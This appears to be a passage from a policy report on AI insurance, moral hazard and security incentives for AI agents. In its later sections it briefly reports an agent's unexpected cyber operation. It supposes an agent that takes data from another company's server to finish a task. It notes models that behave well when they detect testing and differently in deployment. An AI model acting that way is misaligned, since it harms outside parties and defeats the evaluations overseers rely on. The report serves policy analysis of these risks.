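Insurers could also demand audits, because they lose money when the companies they cover cause harm. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* examines when this reduces harm overall. Its author, Cristian Trout, works for an AI insurance company, though the company didn't fund the research.

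*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* begins with reasons why a company may take too little care, one of which is that it can't pay for all the harm it might cause. Suppose an AI company is worth €1 billion, and each year its agents have a 1% chance of causing €10 billion of harm to outsiders. The expected harm is €100 million a year, but the owners can't lose more than the company, so their own expected loss is €10 million. A safeguard that costs €20 million a year and halves the risk would prevent €50 million of expected harm but save the owners only €5 million, so they wouldn't buy it.

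If the law required €10 billion of insurance, a premium that matched the risk would be €100 million without the safeguard and €50 million with it. Buying the safeguard would then save the company €30 million a year after paying for it. But if the insurer couldn't tell whether the safeguard worked and charged everyone the same, the company would save nothing by buying it. Insurance would also have removed the original €5 million incentive to buy the safeguard, which economists call moral hazard.

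Insurers have several ways to limit moral hazard. They can make the insured company pay part of each loss, inspect its safety practices, refuse cover or reject claims after gross negligence. They can also fund safety research. Trout acknowledges that insurers have sometimes failed at this, for example by underpricing policies to win customers or by encouraging superficial compliance.

He expects insurance to reduce harm most when accidents are catastrophic and the victims aren't customers. It adds less for small risks and for accidents that hurt a product's own buyers, because liability and the threat of losing customers already encourage care. The shop's leak is a fairly small loss, so insurance would probably add less there. Ordinary cyber insurers might still require the shop to use a sandbox, as they once required companies to use multi-factor authentication.

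Trout proposes legally requiring a few major AI developers to insure against catastrophic risks through a specialised insurer, ideally a mutual owned by the companies it insures. He would bar developers from relying on "pure captives", insurers owned by the single company they cover, because the risk would stay with that company.

A single mutual insurer owned by a few AI developers wouldn't have to cut prices to beat competitors, and each developer would have a reason to watch the others, because one company's disaster would cost them all. But nobody has the data on AI catastrophes needed to calculate a premium. The developers might also agree on rules that suited all of them, so the government would still have to supervise the mutual.

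### Harm to people outside the market

Agents can also harm outsiders without an attacker's help. NIST noted in its request that a model nobody has tampered with may still pursue the wrong goal. In late July, Soares (2026) described the first reported case of an autonomous agent carrying out an unexpected cyber operation.

Some protections work against both problems. A network limit works regardless of the model's goal, so one that stops a hijacked agent from leaking the shop's data also stops a misbehaving agent from attacking a stranger's server. A company that buys a sandbox to protect its own passwords therefore protects some outsiders too.

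The commercial incentive for security is weaker when only outsiders are at risk. Microsoft took worms seriously partly because the victims were its own customers. If an agent finished a customer's task by taking something from another company's server, the customer might be pleased with the result and never learn how the agent got it. The other company couldn't respond by switching to a competing product, because it wasn't the vendor's customer.

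Testing is also harder. A buyer can check whether a sandbox blocks a forbidden address, but models now more often recognise when someone is testing them, according to Bengio and colleagues. A model might then behave well in the test and differently at work. AI companies may also keep their most capable agents for internal use. The Cyber Resilience Act covers products on the market, so it would not cover those agents. Brundage and colleagues would include internal use in their audits for this reason.

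If a leading developer delayed training its next model by six weeks on its own to work on security, that model might be safer. But competitors close behind could keep working, so everyone else would gain little extra time to prepare unless those companies slowed down too.
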